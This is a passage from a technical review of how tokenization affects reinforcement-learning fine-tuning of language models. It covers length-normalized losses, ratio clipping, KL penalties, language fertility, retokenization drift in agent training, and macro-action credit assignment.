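Most research on these averages is about responses that are longer because they have more content, not because the same content is split into more tokens. Critics of GRPO usually object that a token in a 100-token response has 2.5 times the weight of one in a 250-token response. According to Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, short correct responses therefore get more reinforcement per token than long correct ones, and long wrong responses get a milder penalty per token than short wrong ones. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that Dr. GRPO reduces this bias but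 makes gradients noisier.

There is some evidence for this effect. When *On the Optimal Reasoning Length* used GRPO's average to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the model's incorrect responses tended to be longer than its correct ones. In *Falcon Perception-HD*, short responses were more likely to have positive advantages early in training, so GRPO's weighting pushed the model to report fewer objects.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends the opposite. It advises taking a mean within each response because long responses have more influence on a batch-wide mean. It also presents Dr. GRPO as a remedy, although Dr. GRPO's formula removes the division by response length that the guide recommends. The two criticisms use different standards of fairness. GRPO weights responses equally, while DAPO weights tokens equally, and no average does both when response lengths differ.

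A per-token bias does not necessarily make responses longer. *Cliff* (2026) counts how often an update reinforces the token that ends a response and how often it reinforces one that continues it. It concludes that GRPO encourages longer responses only if the correct responses in a group are longer on average than the incorrect ones. This follows if all tokens have equal weight. GRPO's division by length changes the condition slightly, so that the correct responses must have a lower average value of 1/length than the incorrect ones.

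The two conditions can give opposite results. Suppose the correct responses have 100 and 1,000 tokens and the incorrect ones have 400 each. The correct ones are longer on average, so equal token weights favor longer responses. But their average of 1/length is also higher, because of the 100-token response, so GRPO's weights favor shorter ones.

Both conditions also depend on the tokenizer. If correct solutions contain more arithmetic, a tokenizer that splits numbers into single digits could make them longer than the incorrect ones, while one that groups digits in threes might not.

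Schwab gives a worked example in which dividing by length makes an update harmful. A model succeeds in one step 10% of the time, succeeds in 100 steps 80% of the time, and fails after 100 steps the remaining 10%. Dividing by length reinforces the one-step success so strongly that it takes probability from the 100-step success, and the chance of failure rises.

This requires extreme differences in length. In the example, the direction reverses only if the other outcomes are more than about 33 times as long as the short success. Schwab also checked 1,176 possible policies and found no reversals at length ratios up to 10, though 13% of the policies had one at a ratio of 100. Retokenizing text rarely changes its length that much, so it is unlikely to reverse an update by itself.

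In Schwab's simulation, training with division by length started in the wrong direction but recovered. After 512 sampled attempts, average reward had fallen by 0.004 with division and risen by 0.021 without it. After 8,192 attempts, average reward was higher with division (0.971) than without it (0.955). The simulation is a small artificial process, so it shows only that an early disadvantage can disappear.

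### Clipping words and whole responses

Trainers often reuse the same responses for several updates. After the first one, the policy no longer matches the policy that wrote the responses, so PPO and GRPO track the ratio between each token's new and old probabilities:

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

A token with a positive advantage stops contributing once $w_t$ exceeds $1 + \varepsilon$, and a token with a negative advantage stops once $w_t$ falls below $1 - \varepsilon$. With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, these limits are 1.2 and 0.8.

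Suppose a word in a good response has become 1.32 times as likely. If the word is one token, it is over the limit of 1.2, so training stops reinforcing it. If it is two tokens with ratios of 1.15 each, both are under the limit, so training continues to reinforce them. In principle, a word of three tokens could become $1.2^3 = 1.73$ times as likely before all of its tokens reached the limit.

This extra room exists only if the change is spread over the pieces. If the second piece is forced, the first has a ratio of 1.32 and the limit applies as before. Splitting a word can also cause clipping. If its pieces have ratios of 1.25 and 0.88, the word's overall ratio of 1.10 is within the limit, but the first piece exceeds it.

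The probability ratio has no upper limit for tokens with negative advantages. In *ReSPO*, Chen, Ban and Hsieh (2026) point out that the gradients of these tokens grow in proportion to the ratio and can dominate an update. If a word in a bad response has become four times as likely, it has a weight of 4 as a single token. If the same word is split into two tokens with ratios of 2, each token has a weight of 2, so training corrects the word half as strongly.

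Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) clips whole responses instead. Its ratio is

$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|},$$

which is the geometric mean of the token ratios. The exponent brings the token count back in. If a response has become 1.10 times as likely overall, $s$ is 1.00095 with 100 tokens and 1.00038 with 250. In their comparison, Chen and colleagues set GSPO's upper limit at 1.0004, so a good response would be clipped in the coarser segmentation but not in the finer one.

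Three analyses from 2026 criticize this exponent, all in the context of responses of different lengths. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that it reduces noise but no longer corrects exactly for the difference between the two policies. *VESPO* (2026) shows that the resulting correction weakens as responses get longer, and that responses with the same average change per token get the same weight whatever their length. For example, with an average log-ratio of 0.001, a response of 100 tokens has become 1.11 times as likely and one of 1,000 tokens 2.72 times, but GSPO assigns both a ratio of 1.001. Chen and colleagues repeat this criticism and use the ratio of the whole response without the exponent. That ratio would be the same for every segmentation if each model gave the text the same probability under all of them.

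GSPO's gradient, like GRPO's, contains the factor $1/|y|$. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with both methods under otherwise identical settings, and responses grew longer with GRPO but collapsed to short ones with GSPO. They attribute the collapse to clipping, which in GSPO removes more of the bad responses than of the good ones. Good responses then dominate the update, and division by length favors the short ones among them. Responses grew under GSPO after the researchers added harder math problems, so the data also mattered.

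Their method, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length. This cancels the $1/|y|$ in the gradient but leaves the exponent in the ratio. Compared with GSPO, it raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a math competition, by up to 2.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Base and 6.9% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The competition has only 30 problems, so these gains are uncertain.

### Penalties for drift and for length

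In training on human preferences, the penalty for moving away from the reference model usually applies at every token, while the reward arrives at the end. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the common estimate for one token,

$$\beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\big],$$

whose average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models.

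Each piece of a split word has its own penalty, so it might seem that words split into more pieces pay a larger total. The chain rule of probability shows that splitting alone does not have this effect. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) gives the relevant identity:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right].$$

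The penalty for a whole response is the expected sum of its tokens' penalties. Splitting a word into more tokens divides the word's penalty among them without changing the total. Each token's penalty has the same formula as an implicit reward, so in the earlier salary example the total penalty for "250" is 0.11 whether it is one token or three.

As before, this assumes each model gives the text the same probability under both segmentations. It also assumes the trainer adds up log-ratios. The original GRPO instead uses the estimate $\rho - 1 - \log \rho$, where $\rho$ is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. For "250" this gives 0.43 as one token and 0.27 as three, so the penalty is smaller when the text is split. The difference disappears on average, because the penalty has the same expected value under both segmentations over the policy's own samples.

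Longer text tends to incur a larger penalty. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) separates writing a stretch of text from deciding what to do next, and shows that the penalty for changing how the model writes grows with the length of the stretch. But a longer stretch also contains more choices that can differ from the reference model's, and extra tokens that are forced under both the policy and the reference model add nothing to the penalty. Rare words may still incur a larger penalty if the policy changes more on them. Because tokenizers split rare words into many pieces, the number of pieces could then look like the cause.

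Penalties for length are another matter, because they count tokens directly. In one set of experiments by Chen and colleagues, a correct answer scored +1 and a wrong one −1, minus a penalty of

$$\max\left\{0,\ \frac{|y| - 4096}{4096}\right\},$$

with a limit of 8,192 tokens. A correct answer of 3,500 tokens keeps its full score. If the same text took 7,000 tokens, the score would fall to 0.29, and at 8,750 tokens the answer would be cut off. Liu and colleagues used a similar but milder penalty, which starts at 28,672 tokens for their text models and reaches 0.3 at the limit of 32,768. These penalties change the reward for the whole response, so no choice of average can undo them.

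### Differences between languages

Fertility varies far more between languages than between ordinary English texts. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) measured it with six tokenizers on translations of the same short texts. The last two columns of the table apply the earlier formulas to these figures. One shows the signal left after ten words at a factor of 0.95 per token. The other shows the weight of a response in a batch-wide mean if the only other response is in English and has the same number of words.

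| Language | Average tokens per word | Range across tokenizers | Signal left after ten words | Share of weight next to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.23 | 1.21–1.25 | 0.53 | 50% |
| French | 1.52 | 1.40–1.67 | 0.46 | 55% |
| Polish | 2.25 | 1.88–2.60 | 0.32 | 65% |
| Ukrainian | 2.66 | 2.16–3.62 | 0.26 | 68% |
| Finnish | 2.99 | 2.61–3.41 | 0.22 | 71% |
| Greek | 3.09 | 2.29–5.73 | 0.20 | 72% |

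Qwen3's tokenizer has the highest figure for Greek, 5.73 tokens per word. At that rate, only 0.05 of a signal is left after ten words, and the Greek response has 82% of the weight. The same tokenizer splits the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" into nine tokens, while Gemma 2's splits it into four. These comparisons are approximate because languages also use different numbers of words for the same content.

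Higher fertility is associated with lower accuracy, but this correlation is weak evidence of how fertility affects training. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares fertility and accuracy in 16 African languages, using ten models and five school and university subjects. Accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50 combinations of model and subject, and 12 of these relationships remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In those 12, each extra token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points. But tokenizers split a language into more pieces when their training data contain little of it, and models usually have little training in the same languages. The study does not separate the effect of fertility from the effect of this limited training.

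In the largest relevant training study, *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models on reasoning tasks in 11 languages, with a DAPO-style loss and no KL penalty. Some runs used a reward for reasoning in English, and others used a reward for reasoning in the language of the prompt. For languages included in training, results were on average 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points better with the English reward, depending on the model. The advantage was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German.

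Token counts could contribute to this gap, because the two rewards lead to responses in different languages. The models' weaker command of Bengali, Telugu and Swahili could also contribute. The average gap is small even with both effects combined, so token counts probably did little harm in these runs unless something else offset that harm.

Several other differences between languages remained when the models reasoned mostly in English. Under the English reward, when models trained on a single language were prompted in that language, about 91% of their responses were in English. Response lengths should therefore have depended much less on the fertility of the prompt's language, and GRPO does not train on the prompt's tokens. Yet training on Swahili prompts transferred less well to other languages than training on prompts in most other languages did. Some Qwen3 models also became much worse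 at tasks with English content after training on Swahili or Telugu, but not after training on any other single language. Differences in how finely the tokenizer splits responses probably don't explain these results.

Dobler and colleagues also found that direct training worked well in languages with little training data. Training on Swahili raised accuracy on Swahili versions of the training tasks by 32.2 points, while training on English raised accuracy on English versions by 25.9 points. Swahili may have had more room to improve. In both cases, the batches contained prompts in only one language, so a batch-wide mean could not favor one prompt language over another.

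Such an imbalance could arise when a batch mixes languages and the model answers each prompt in the language of that prompt. It could also arise within a group of responses to one prompt, if some are in English and others are not. The study does not isolate either effect, and it used one training run per setting. Dong and Qin rule out language as a confounder by splitting some tokens of a sampled response without changing its text.

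## Training on tokens the model did not sample

Some training software updates a model on tokens that the model never sampled. The text, reward and advantage are correct, but the credit goes to a different tokenization of the response.

### From tokens to text and back

This happens mainly with agents, which call tools and continue writing after they read the results. The program that runs an agent usually exchanges text with the model, not tokens:

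1. The model samples tokens.
2. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, decodes them into text.
3. The agent program finds a tool call in the text, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The engine tokenizes the whole conversation again for the model's next turn, and the trainer later does the same to compute the update.

Tokenizing the text again does not always recover the original tokens, because the tokenizer always splits a given text in the same canonical way, and the model may have sampled a different split. *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post from the vLLM inference engine project, gives the example of a model that generates "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING", which the tokenizer later encodes as "HAV" and "ING". Re-encoding can also change the number of tokens. In an example from NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections*, "Ski" and "nny" become the single token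 "Skinny".

If the response with "HAVING" succeeds, training makes "HAV" more likely, although the model sampled "H". If the response fails, training makes "HAV" less likely, and other tokens, including "H", tend to gain probability. The penalty can therefore make the segmentation that the model used in the failed response more likely.

Re-encoding also changes the context of the tokens after the word. The model sampled them after "H" and "AVING", but the trainer computes their probabilities after "HAV" and "ING". LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) warns that a token's probability can differ greatly between two such contexts, even if the engine and the trainer use identical weights.

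### Changed text and numerical differences

Engineers call this problem retokenization drift, but they often also use the term for changes to the text. In an example from Prime Intellect's *renderers* (2026), a model writes "false" in a tool call, and the software converts it into a true-or-false value and later writes it back as "False". Some software also repairs invalid tool calls, and according to vLLM's post, training then can't correct the model's mistakes.

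Chat templates, which turn a list of messages into one text, can also change a conversation. The default templates of some reasoning models delete earlier reasoning when a new user message arrives. Dong and Qin tested templates and tool calls on a few constructed cases. Applying a template again changed the text in four of six cases, and rewriting a tool call changed it in all nine. The tokens never changed when the text stayed the same, so these problems are largely separate from segmentation.

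Numerical mismatch is a separate problem, in which the engine and the trainer give the same tokens slightly different probabilities because their low-level code differs. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared an ordinary engine with one that exactly reproduces the trainer's probabilities. The training reward of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 0.574 to 0.255 with the ordinary engine but reached 0.753 with the exact one. Because numerical mismatch can also destabilize training, an unstable run is weak evidence of re-encoding.

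The two problems can also be hard to separate. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that works in a computer terminal. They kept the sampled tokens and made the trainer use the same parts of the network as the engine for each token. Together, these changes reduced the average gap in log-probability between engine and trainer from 0.021 to 0.013, but the researchers did not measure the effect of either change alone.

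### Why importance weights cannot repair the mismatch

Trainers can reduce the effects of numerical mismatch with importance weights. The weight for a token is the trainer's probability for it divided by the engine's, so a token that the engine samples too often counts for less. Both probabilities must be for the same token in the same context.

Re-encoding breaks the match between the engine's token probabilities and the trainer's. Suppose the engine gave "H" a probability of 0.01, and the trainer gives "HAV" a probability of 0.7. Dividing the trainer's probability by the engine's gives a weight of 70, but the two probabilities belong to different tokens. If two tokens merge into one, every later token is also paired with the wrong original probability. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) describes training runs that eventually crash because the two lists of probabilities have different lengths.

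A trainer can avoid the crash by computing both probabilities itself on the re-encoded tokens. All the weights are then 1 at the first step, so they correct nothing, although this looks like perfect agreement. More fundamentally, a weight on "HAV" can only strengthen or weaken that token's update, not turn it into an update to "H".

### Keeping the sampled tokens

The remedy is to store the IDs of the sampled tokens and train on those. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return these IDs alongside the text. Hugging Face's guide summarizes the method as "never re-encode tokens you've decoded". The agent program can still decode a response to look for a tool call, but it tokenizes only new text, such as the tool's result, and appends the resulting tokens to the stored ones. It also marks which tokens the model wrote, so that training ignores the rest. *ProRL Agent* (2026), *Polar* (2026) and *Miles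 v0.1* (2026) describe training systems that preserve sampled tokens this way.

This works only if adding a tool result leaves the earlier part of the conversation unchanged. Hugging Face tested the templates of 19 model families, and 18 met this condition. Qwen3's template did not, because it removes an empty reasoning block when a tool result follows, but a one-line change fixes this.

The model's next prompt also needs to contain the stored tokens. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Lightning v1.0* that restoring them afterwards creates a new mismatch. If the model generated its second turn after "HAV" and "ING", a trainer that puts "H" and "AVING" back evaluates that turn in a different context from the one in which it was generated. Yang and colleagues checked 1,402 samples and found no re-encoded tokens among those that training updated, but their check allowed re-encoded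 copies of earlier responses in later prompts, so it does not rule out this mismatch.

He and colleagues instead start a new training sample wherever the stored tokens differ from the next prompt. Every sampled token then keeps its original context, but the trainer has to process the earlier conversation again for each new sample. Prime Intellect estimates that a five-turn conversation split after every turn takes about three times as much computation as an unsplit one.

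Splitting a rollout into several samples can also change its credit. Suppose one of two rollouts succeeds with a score of 1 and the other fails with a score of 0. The group average is 0.5, so their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. If re-encoding splits the successful rollout into three samples and the trainer averages over samples, the average becomes 0.75. The advantages are then +0.25 and −0.75, so a tokenization artifact has changed the credit for every token in both rollouts.

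Averaging over whole rollouts avoids this. When He and colleagues trained a coding agent, each rollout was split into 2.4 samples on average, but they do not report how many of the splits came from re-encoding. Computing advantages over rollouts alone lowered the best validation score from 35.0% to 33.1%. Also giving each rollout equal weight in the loss raised the score to 38.2%. Each result comes from a single run, so the evidence for combining the two changes is weak.

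Keeping token IDs can't help when an agent deliberately rewrites its history, for example by replacing old turns with a summary. Hugging Face's guide recommends training only on what the model writes after the last rewrite, which may be a small part of a long task. Programs that return slightly altered copies of the model's messages also cause difficulty. *Miles v0.1* lets users choose how closely a copy must match the original. The loosest setting ignores tool calls, so the stored history can contain a call that the agent never made.

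### How far a few splits move an update

Dong and Qin measured how a change in segmentation affects a single update. They had Qwen2.5-0.5B solve three-digit addition problems, then computed two updates from the same checkpoint on the same eight rollouts. They used the tokens the model had sampled for the first update, and for the second, they split some of those tokens in two. The text, rewards and advantages were identical.

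Let $\Delta W$ be the change an update makes to the trained parameters. The distance between the two updates, relative to their average length, is

$$c = \frac{\|\Delta W_{\text{sampled}} - \Delta W_{\text{split}}\|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\Delta W_{\text{sampled}}\| + \|\Delta W_{\text{split}}\|\right)}.$$

This is 0 for identical updates and 2 for opposite ones of equal length. For comparison, the researchers computed the same distance between the original update and an update on eight different rollouts from the same task. Their main measure is the ratio of the two average distances:

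$$R = \frac{\text{average } c \text{ after splitting tokens}}{\text{average } c \text{ after replacing the batch}}.$$

If $R$ is 1, splitting tokens changes the update as much as replacing all the data does. That is a large change, because updates on different batches had a cosine similarity of only 0.308 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions).

Splitting one randomly chosen token per rollout, about one token in 25, gave an $R$ of 0.556. The responses were short sentences such as "The answer is 579". Qwen's tokenizer already treats every digit as a separate token, so the splits fell on the surrounding words, not on the digits that determined the reward.

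$R$ rose with the share of tokens split in all four models:

| Model | 3% of tokens split | 10% | About a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.475 | 0.730 | 0.945 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.56 | 0.82 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.52 | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

Larger models were not consistently less sensitive. Llama had the lowest values, but it differs from the Qwen models in much more than its vocabulary. At the same shares, $R$ for Qwen2.5-0.5B averaged 0.655 on GSM8K and 0.717 on addition.

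$R$ also depended on which token was split. With one split per rollout, $R$ was 0.715 for the earliest token that could be split and 0.433 for the latest. An early split changes the context of more later tokens, but this explains only part of the difference. When Dong and Qin compared splits that left the same share of the response after the first split, early and late splits still gave different values. The earliest and latest tokens are also different words with different probabilities, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of position.

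These measurements used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. Training all parameters lowered the average $R$ from 0.764 to 0.511. The optimizer, which turns gradients into parameter changes, could also have exaggerated the effect. With the raw gradient, $R$ fell from 0.475 to 0.344 at the smallest share of splits but rose from 0.945 to 0.972 at the largest. The effect also remained under five training objectives, which differed in how they averaged over tokens and clipped probability ratios.

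### Whether the differences add up

A large difference in one update might not matter if differences from many batches cancel out. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the original and split updates on batch $i$. Dong and Qin measured how well these differences align:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{average of } \langle d_i, d_j \rangle \text{ over pairs of batches}}{\text{average of } \|d_i\|^2}.$$

The product in angle brackets is positive when two differences point in similar directions, so $\rho$ is 0 if they have no common direction on average and 1 if they are identical. The value of $\rho$ rose from 0.026 when 3% of tokens were split to 0.145 when a third were. Splitting only the earliest possible token in each rollout gave 0.160. Replacing the batch gave about 0.01, but this varied enough that 0.026 is not clearly higher.

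Even a small common direction can matter, because random differences partly cancel while the common part keeps growing. The squared length of the sum of $N$ differences is

$$N\,\overline{\|d\|^2}\,\big(1 + (N-1)\rho\big),$$

where $\overline{\|d\|^2}$ is their average squared length. The common part becomes larger than the random part after about 8 batches with a third of the tokens split, and after about 40 with 3% split.

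This calculation applies to batches at a single checkpoint. The alignment was still 0.092 after 64 initial updates, but Dong and Qin did not test whether the common direction stays the same as the model changes. If that direction changes during training, the differences could still cancel.

The same argument suggests that $R$ could be higher in ordinary training, which uses larger batches. A larger batch averages out more of the variation between batches but does not remove the shared effect of splitting. For one random split per rollout, Dong and Qin predict that $R$ would double at about 650 rollouts per batch. They did not test this.

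### A two-letter example

Dong and Qin prove that, in a simple model whose probabilities are stored in tables, no choice of token weights can remove the dependence on segmentation.

The model writes one of four strings: aa, ab, ba or bb. A coarse tokenizer treats each string as one token, so the model's table has a single row of four probabilities. A fine tokenizer treats each letter as a token, so the table has three rows: one for the first letter, one for the second letter after "a", and one for the second letter after "b". Each string's starting probability is the same in both tables.

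Suppose the model samples ab and gets a reward. A gradient step changes the logits, the scores that determine the probabilities in a row. With step size $\lambda$, it raises the sampled token's logit by $\lambda(1-\pi)$ and lowers every other logit in the row by $\lambda\pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability of the token whose logit is changing.

In the coarse table, ba and bb are in the same row as ab, so the step lowers both. The more likely of the two falls further, which changes their ratio:

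$$\Delta \log \frac{\pi(ba)}{\pi(bb)} = \lambda\,\big(\pi(bb) - \pi(ba)\big).$$

In the fine table, the step changes the row for the first letter and the row after "a". It does not change the row after "b", which determines the ratio of ba to bb, so that ratio stays the same whatever the weights.

The following numbers illustrate this, with a step size of 1 for every sampled token:

| String | Before | After the coarse step | After the fine step |
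|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.200 | 0.145 | 0.169 |
| ab (sampled) | 0.300 | 0.536 | 0.563 |
| ba | 0.400 | 0.238 | 0.215 |
| bb | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.054 |
| Ratio of ba to bb | 4.00 | 2.96 | 4.00 |

Different weights could make the probability of ab match, but not the whole table. The coarse step keeps the ratio of ba to bb at 4 only if its size is zero, in which case it changes no probabilities. The fine step must then change none either, so both of its weights must be zero, because any nonzero weight on the first letter changes the probability of starting with "a", and any nonzero weight on the second changes the probability of "b" after "a".

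The proof holds however the weights are calculated, so it covers division by length, clipping and whole-response ratios. The only exception is when ba and bb are equally likely. The coarse step then lowers both equally, and suitable weights can make the two updates agree. For instance, if all four strings have a probability of 0.25, a coarse step of size 1 matches a fine step with weights of about 0.62 on the first letter and 1 on the second. But a weighting rule that varies smoothly and works for every starting distribution must set every weight to zero.

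In this example, both segmentations receive the same reward. Equal total credit does not guarantee equal updates, because the segmentation also determines which strings compete directly for probability.

The proof does not automatically extend to neural networks because it relies on the row after "b" staying fixed while the model learns from ab. A network uses the same parameters in every context, so learning what follows "a" also changes its predictions after "b". This could reduce or increase the disagreement between segmentations. The five objectives that Dong and Qin tested all left a substantial difference in real networks, but this does not rule out that another weighting would work.

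### How often re-encoding changes tokens

Dong and Qin chose how many tokens to split, so their values of $R$ measure sensitivity, not the damage in a typical training run. To measure how often re-encoding changes tokens without deliberate splitting, they sampled 2,048 responses in each of 12 settings, decoded them and tokenized the text again. The table shows the percentage of responses with at least one changed token.

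| Model | Addition | GSM8K | GSM8K with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.20% | 4.05% | 5.18% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.05% | 0.39% | 0.15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0.05% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34% | 0.24% | 0.05% |

Up to 5.2% of responses changed, but an affected response differed in only 2.6 tokens on average. In every setting, at most 0.08% of all sampled tokens changed, compared with at least 3% in the splitting experiments.

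Re-encoding also mostly merged tokens, whereas the experiments had split tokens that the model had sampled whole. Of 274 stretches of text with different tokens, re-encoding merged tokens in 201, moved a boundary in 65 and split tokens in 8. Dong and Qin could not test merging properly because the sampled responses contained too few pairs of tokens to merge. In the few batches with a merge, the effect per changed token was of the same order of magnitude as for splitting.

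Other kinds of training could produce more changes, because the audit covered English math problems, while earlier work found that most non-canonical responses were code or non-English text. The sampling method also excluded the least likely tokens at each step, which probably removed some unusual segmentations.

Tool calls might add mismatches where the model's text meets the tool's. Dong and Qin simulated this with GSM8K solutions that contain calculator results. Tokenizing the model's and the calculator's text together instead of separately changed the tokens at only 19 of 8,564 boundaries. In all 19 cases, the tokenizer merged an equals sign from the model with a decimal point or minus sign from the calculator.

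These low rates are hard to reconcile with what Zong, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *AT²PO*. When they tried to reproduce an earlier method for training search agents, Qwen3 models often collapsed early in training. The original code converted responses to text and tokenized the conversation again before each update. Training of Qwen3-4B became stable when the researchers kept the sampled token IDs instead. They blame re-encoding but did not count how many tokens it changed. Conversations with several searches may produce far more mismatches than single answers do, or the two versions of the code may have differed in some other way.

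### Whether final accuracy suffers

Dong and Qin also tested whether splitting tokens makes a trained model worse. They sampled 768 GSM8K responses from Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained two copies of the model on them, with the same batches in the same order. One copy trained on the sampled tokens, and the other on the same responses with 10% of the tokens split. They repeated this with 18 random seeds.

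The copy trained on the sampled tokens had higher final accuracy in 14 of the 18 pairs, which would be unlikely if both were equally good ($p = 0.031$). It was ahead by 1.6 percentage points on average, but the 95% interval runs from −1.2 to 3.8, so the average effect could be zero or slightly negative. Final accuracy was very noisy. In 16 other pairs, both copies trained on the sampled tokens and only the order of the batches differed, and the gap between them still had a standard deviation of 9.9 points.

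The result looks stronger under the analysis Dong and Qin registered before the experiment, which excluded any pair in which the copy trained on the sampled tokens finished below 10% accuracy. This removed two pairs and raised the average lead to 2.9 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 4.6.

That rule is biased because it depends on the score of only one of the two copies. If the copy trained on the sampled tokens scores 5% and the other scores 25%, the pair favors splitting, and the rule drops it. If the scores are reversed, the rule keeps the pair. Both of the dropped pairs favored splitting. Dong and Qin recognized the problem and departed from their plan by making the analysis of all 18 pairs their main result.

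The researchers had also completed 112 earlier comparisons, not counting those where both copies reached the lowest or highest possible accuracy. The copy trained on the sampled tokens finished ahead in 82, the other copy finished ahead in 25, and 5 were ties. These results point in the same direction, but the runs mix different tasks, models and shares of split tokens, and the researchers had not planned them as a single test.

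In the 18 planned pairs, neither copy generated new responses during training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that learns unusual segmentations could start to sample them, which might increase the effect. However, the share of altered tokens was at least 125 times the share found in the audit. If the effect shrinks with the number of altered tokens, re-encoding at the audited rates would lower performance by far less than 1.6 points, too little to detect in an experiment of this size.

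## Words, phrases and steps as units of credit

Dong and Qin split tokens and found that the training update changed. Other researchers have instead joined tokens into larger units before assigning credit. They usually report better models than with ordinary token-by-token training, and some conclude that tokens are too small to be rewarded individually. But while a larger unit may match a meaningful piece of text, it also leaves fewer credits to estimate and fewer steps between a choice and its reward.

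### Joining tokens into macro-actions

*MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes its method as "reversing tokenization". The method joins neighboring tokens into macro-actions, an idea from older research on planning, and PPO then treats each macro-action as one decision. The paper's example is "Big Apple", which loses the meaning "New York City" if "Big" and "Apple" are separate decisions. The method changes only how credit is calculated. The model still writes one token at a time with its old vocabulary, because adding an entry for every phrase would mean retraining it.

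Chai and colleagues tried four rules for ending a macro-action:

- Fixed length: it ends after a set number of tokens, normally five.
- Random length: it ends after 2, 3, 5 or 10 tokens, in shuffled order.
- Parsing: a parser builds a tree of the response's grammar, and a phrase becomes a macro-action once it has fewer than five tokens. A single leftover token, such as a period, joins the macro-action before it.
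- Perplexity: it continues as long as each new token lowers the perplexity under the reference model, and ends when a token would raise it.

The fixed-length rule only loosely reverses tokenization because it also counts tokens. At the tokens-per-word rates Ovcharov measured, five tokens cover about four English words, but less than one Greek word under Qwen3's tokenizer. The parsing rule also depends on the tokenizer. Chai and colleagues fall back on ordinary PPO where the parser's own tokenizer splits text differently from the model's.

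### Value and probability over a group of tokens

For a macro-action $\omega$, the probability ratio that PPO clips is the product of the ratios of its tokens:

$$w_\omega = \prod_{t \in \omega} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

This removes one effect of segmentation on clipping. The earlier word, whose two tokens each had a ratio of 1.15, would now exceed the limit of 1.2, just as it would as a single token. However, the code in the paper's appendix clips each token's ratio separately and shares only the advantage within the group, so both tokens would stay under the limit. If the experiments used this code, they tested the effect of sharing advantages and did not test joint clipping.

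The value network still produces one estimate per token, and the value of a macro-action is the average of these estimates:

$$V_\omega = \frac{1}{|\omega|} \sum_{t \in \omega} V(s_t).$$

Its reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards, and generalized advantage estimation then runs from one macro-action to the next.

Averaging can understate a word's credit. In the earlier example, the chance of a correct answer was 0.40 before a word, 0.45 after its first token and 0.70 after both its second and third. As a macro-action, the word has a value of about 0.52, the average of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. If the next macro-action has a value of 0.70, the word's credit is 0.18 instead of 0.30, because the average includes states that the word's own tokens have already improved. Chai and colleagues also tried using only the last token's value and giving later tokens more weight, but equal weights produced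 the highest reward scores. Using only the value before the word would give it the full 0.30, but none of the three options does this.

Grouping also makes signals fade more slowly as they pass back to earlier tokens. Both methods used a $\gamma$ of 1 and a $\lambda$ of 0.95, but ordinary PPO applies $\lambda$ once per token and the new method applies it once per macro-action. The summaries in the training data average about 35 tokens. At that length, a signal from the last token reaches the first with a weight of $0.95^{34} = 0.17$ in ordinary PPO. With seven macro-actions of five tokens each, the weight is $0.95^6 = 0.74$. Ordinary PPO could get almost the same weight (0.71) without grouping by raising $\lambda$ to 0.99.

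### How much macro-actions helped

Chai and colleagues trained two of Google's Gemma models on three tasks, using groups of five tokens. The table shows the final reward model scores. Each task and model size had its own reward model, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Model | Ordinary PPO | With macro-actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Gemma-2B | 0.84 | 1.41 |
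| | Gemma-7B | 1.90 | 2.47 |
| Dialogue | Gemma-2B | 1.31 | 1.55 |
| | Gemma-7B | 1.05 | 1.24 |
| Answers to questions | Gemma-2B | −0.62 | −0.60 |
| | Gemma-7B | −0.61 | −0.56 |

A reward model's scores have no natural zero, so the paper's figure of 68% for the first improvement means little. The smaller model scored −0.64 on summaries before reinforcement learning. PPO raised its score by 1.48, and macro-actions raised it by 2.05, or 39% more. The smaller model also learned faster with macro-actions, taking 1,700 updates to reach the score that PPO reached after 3,700.

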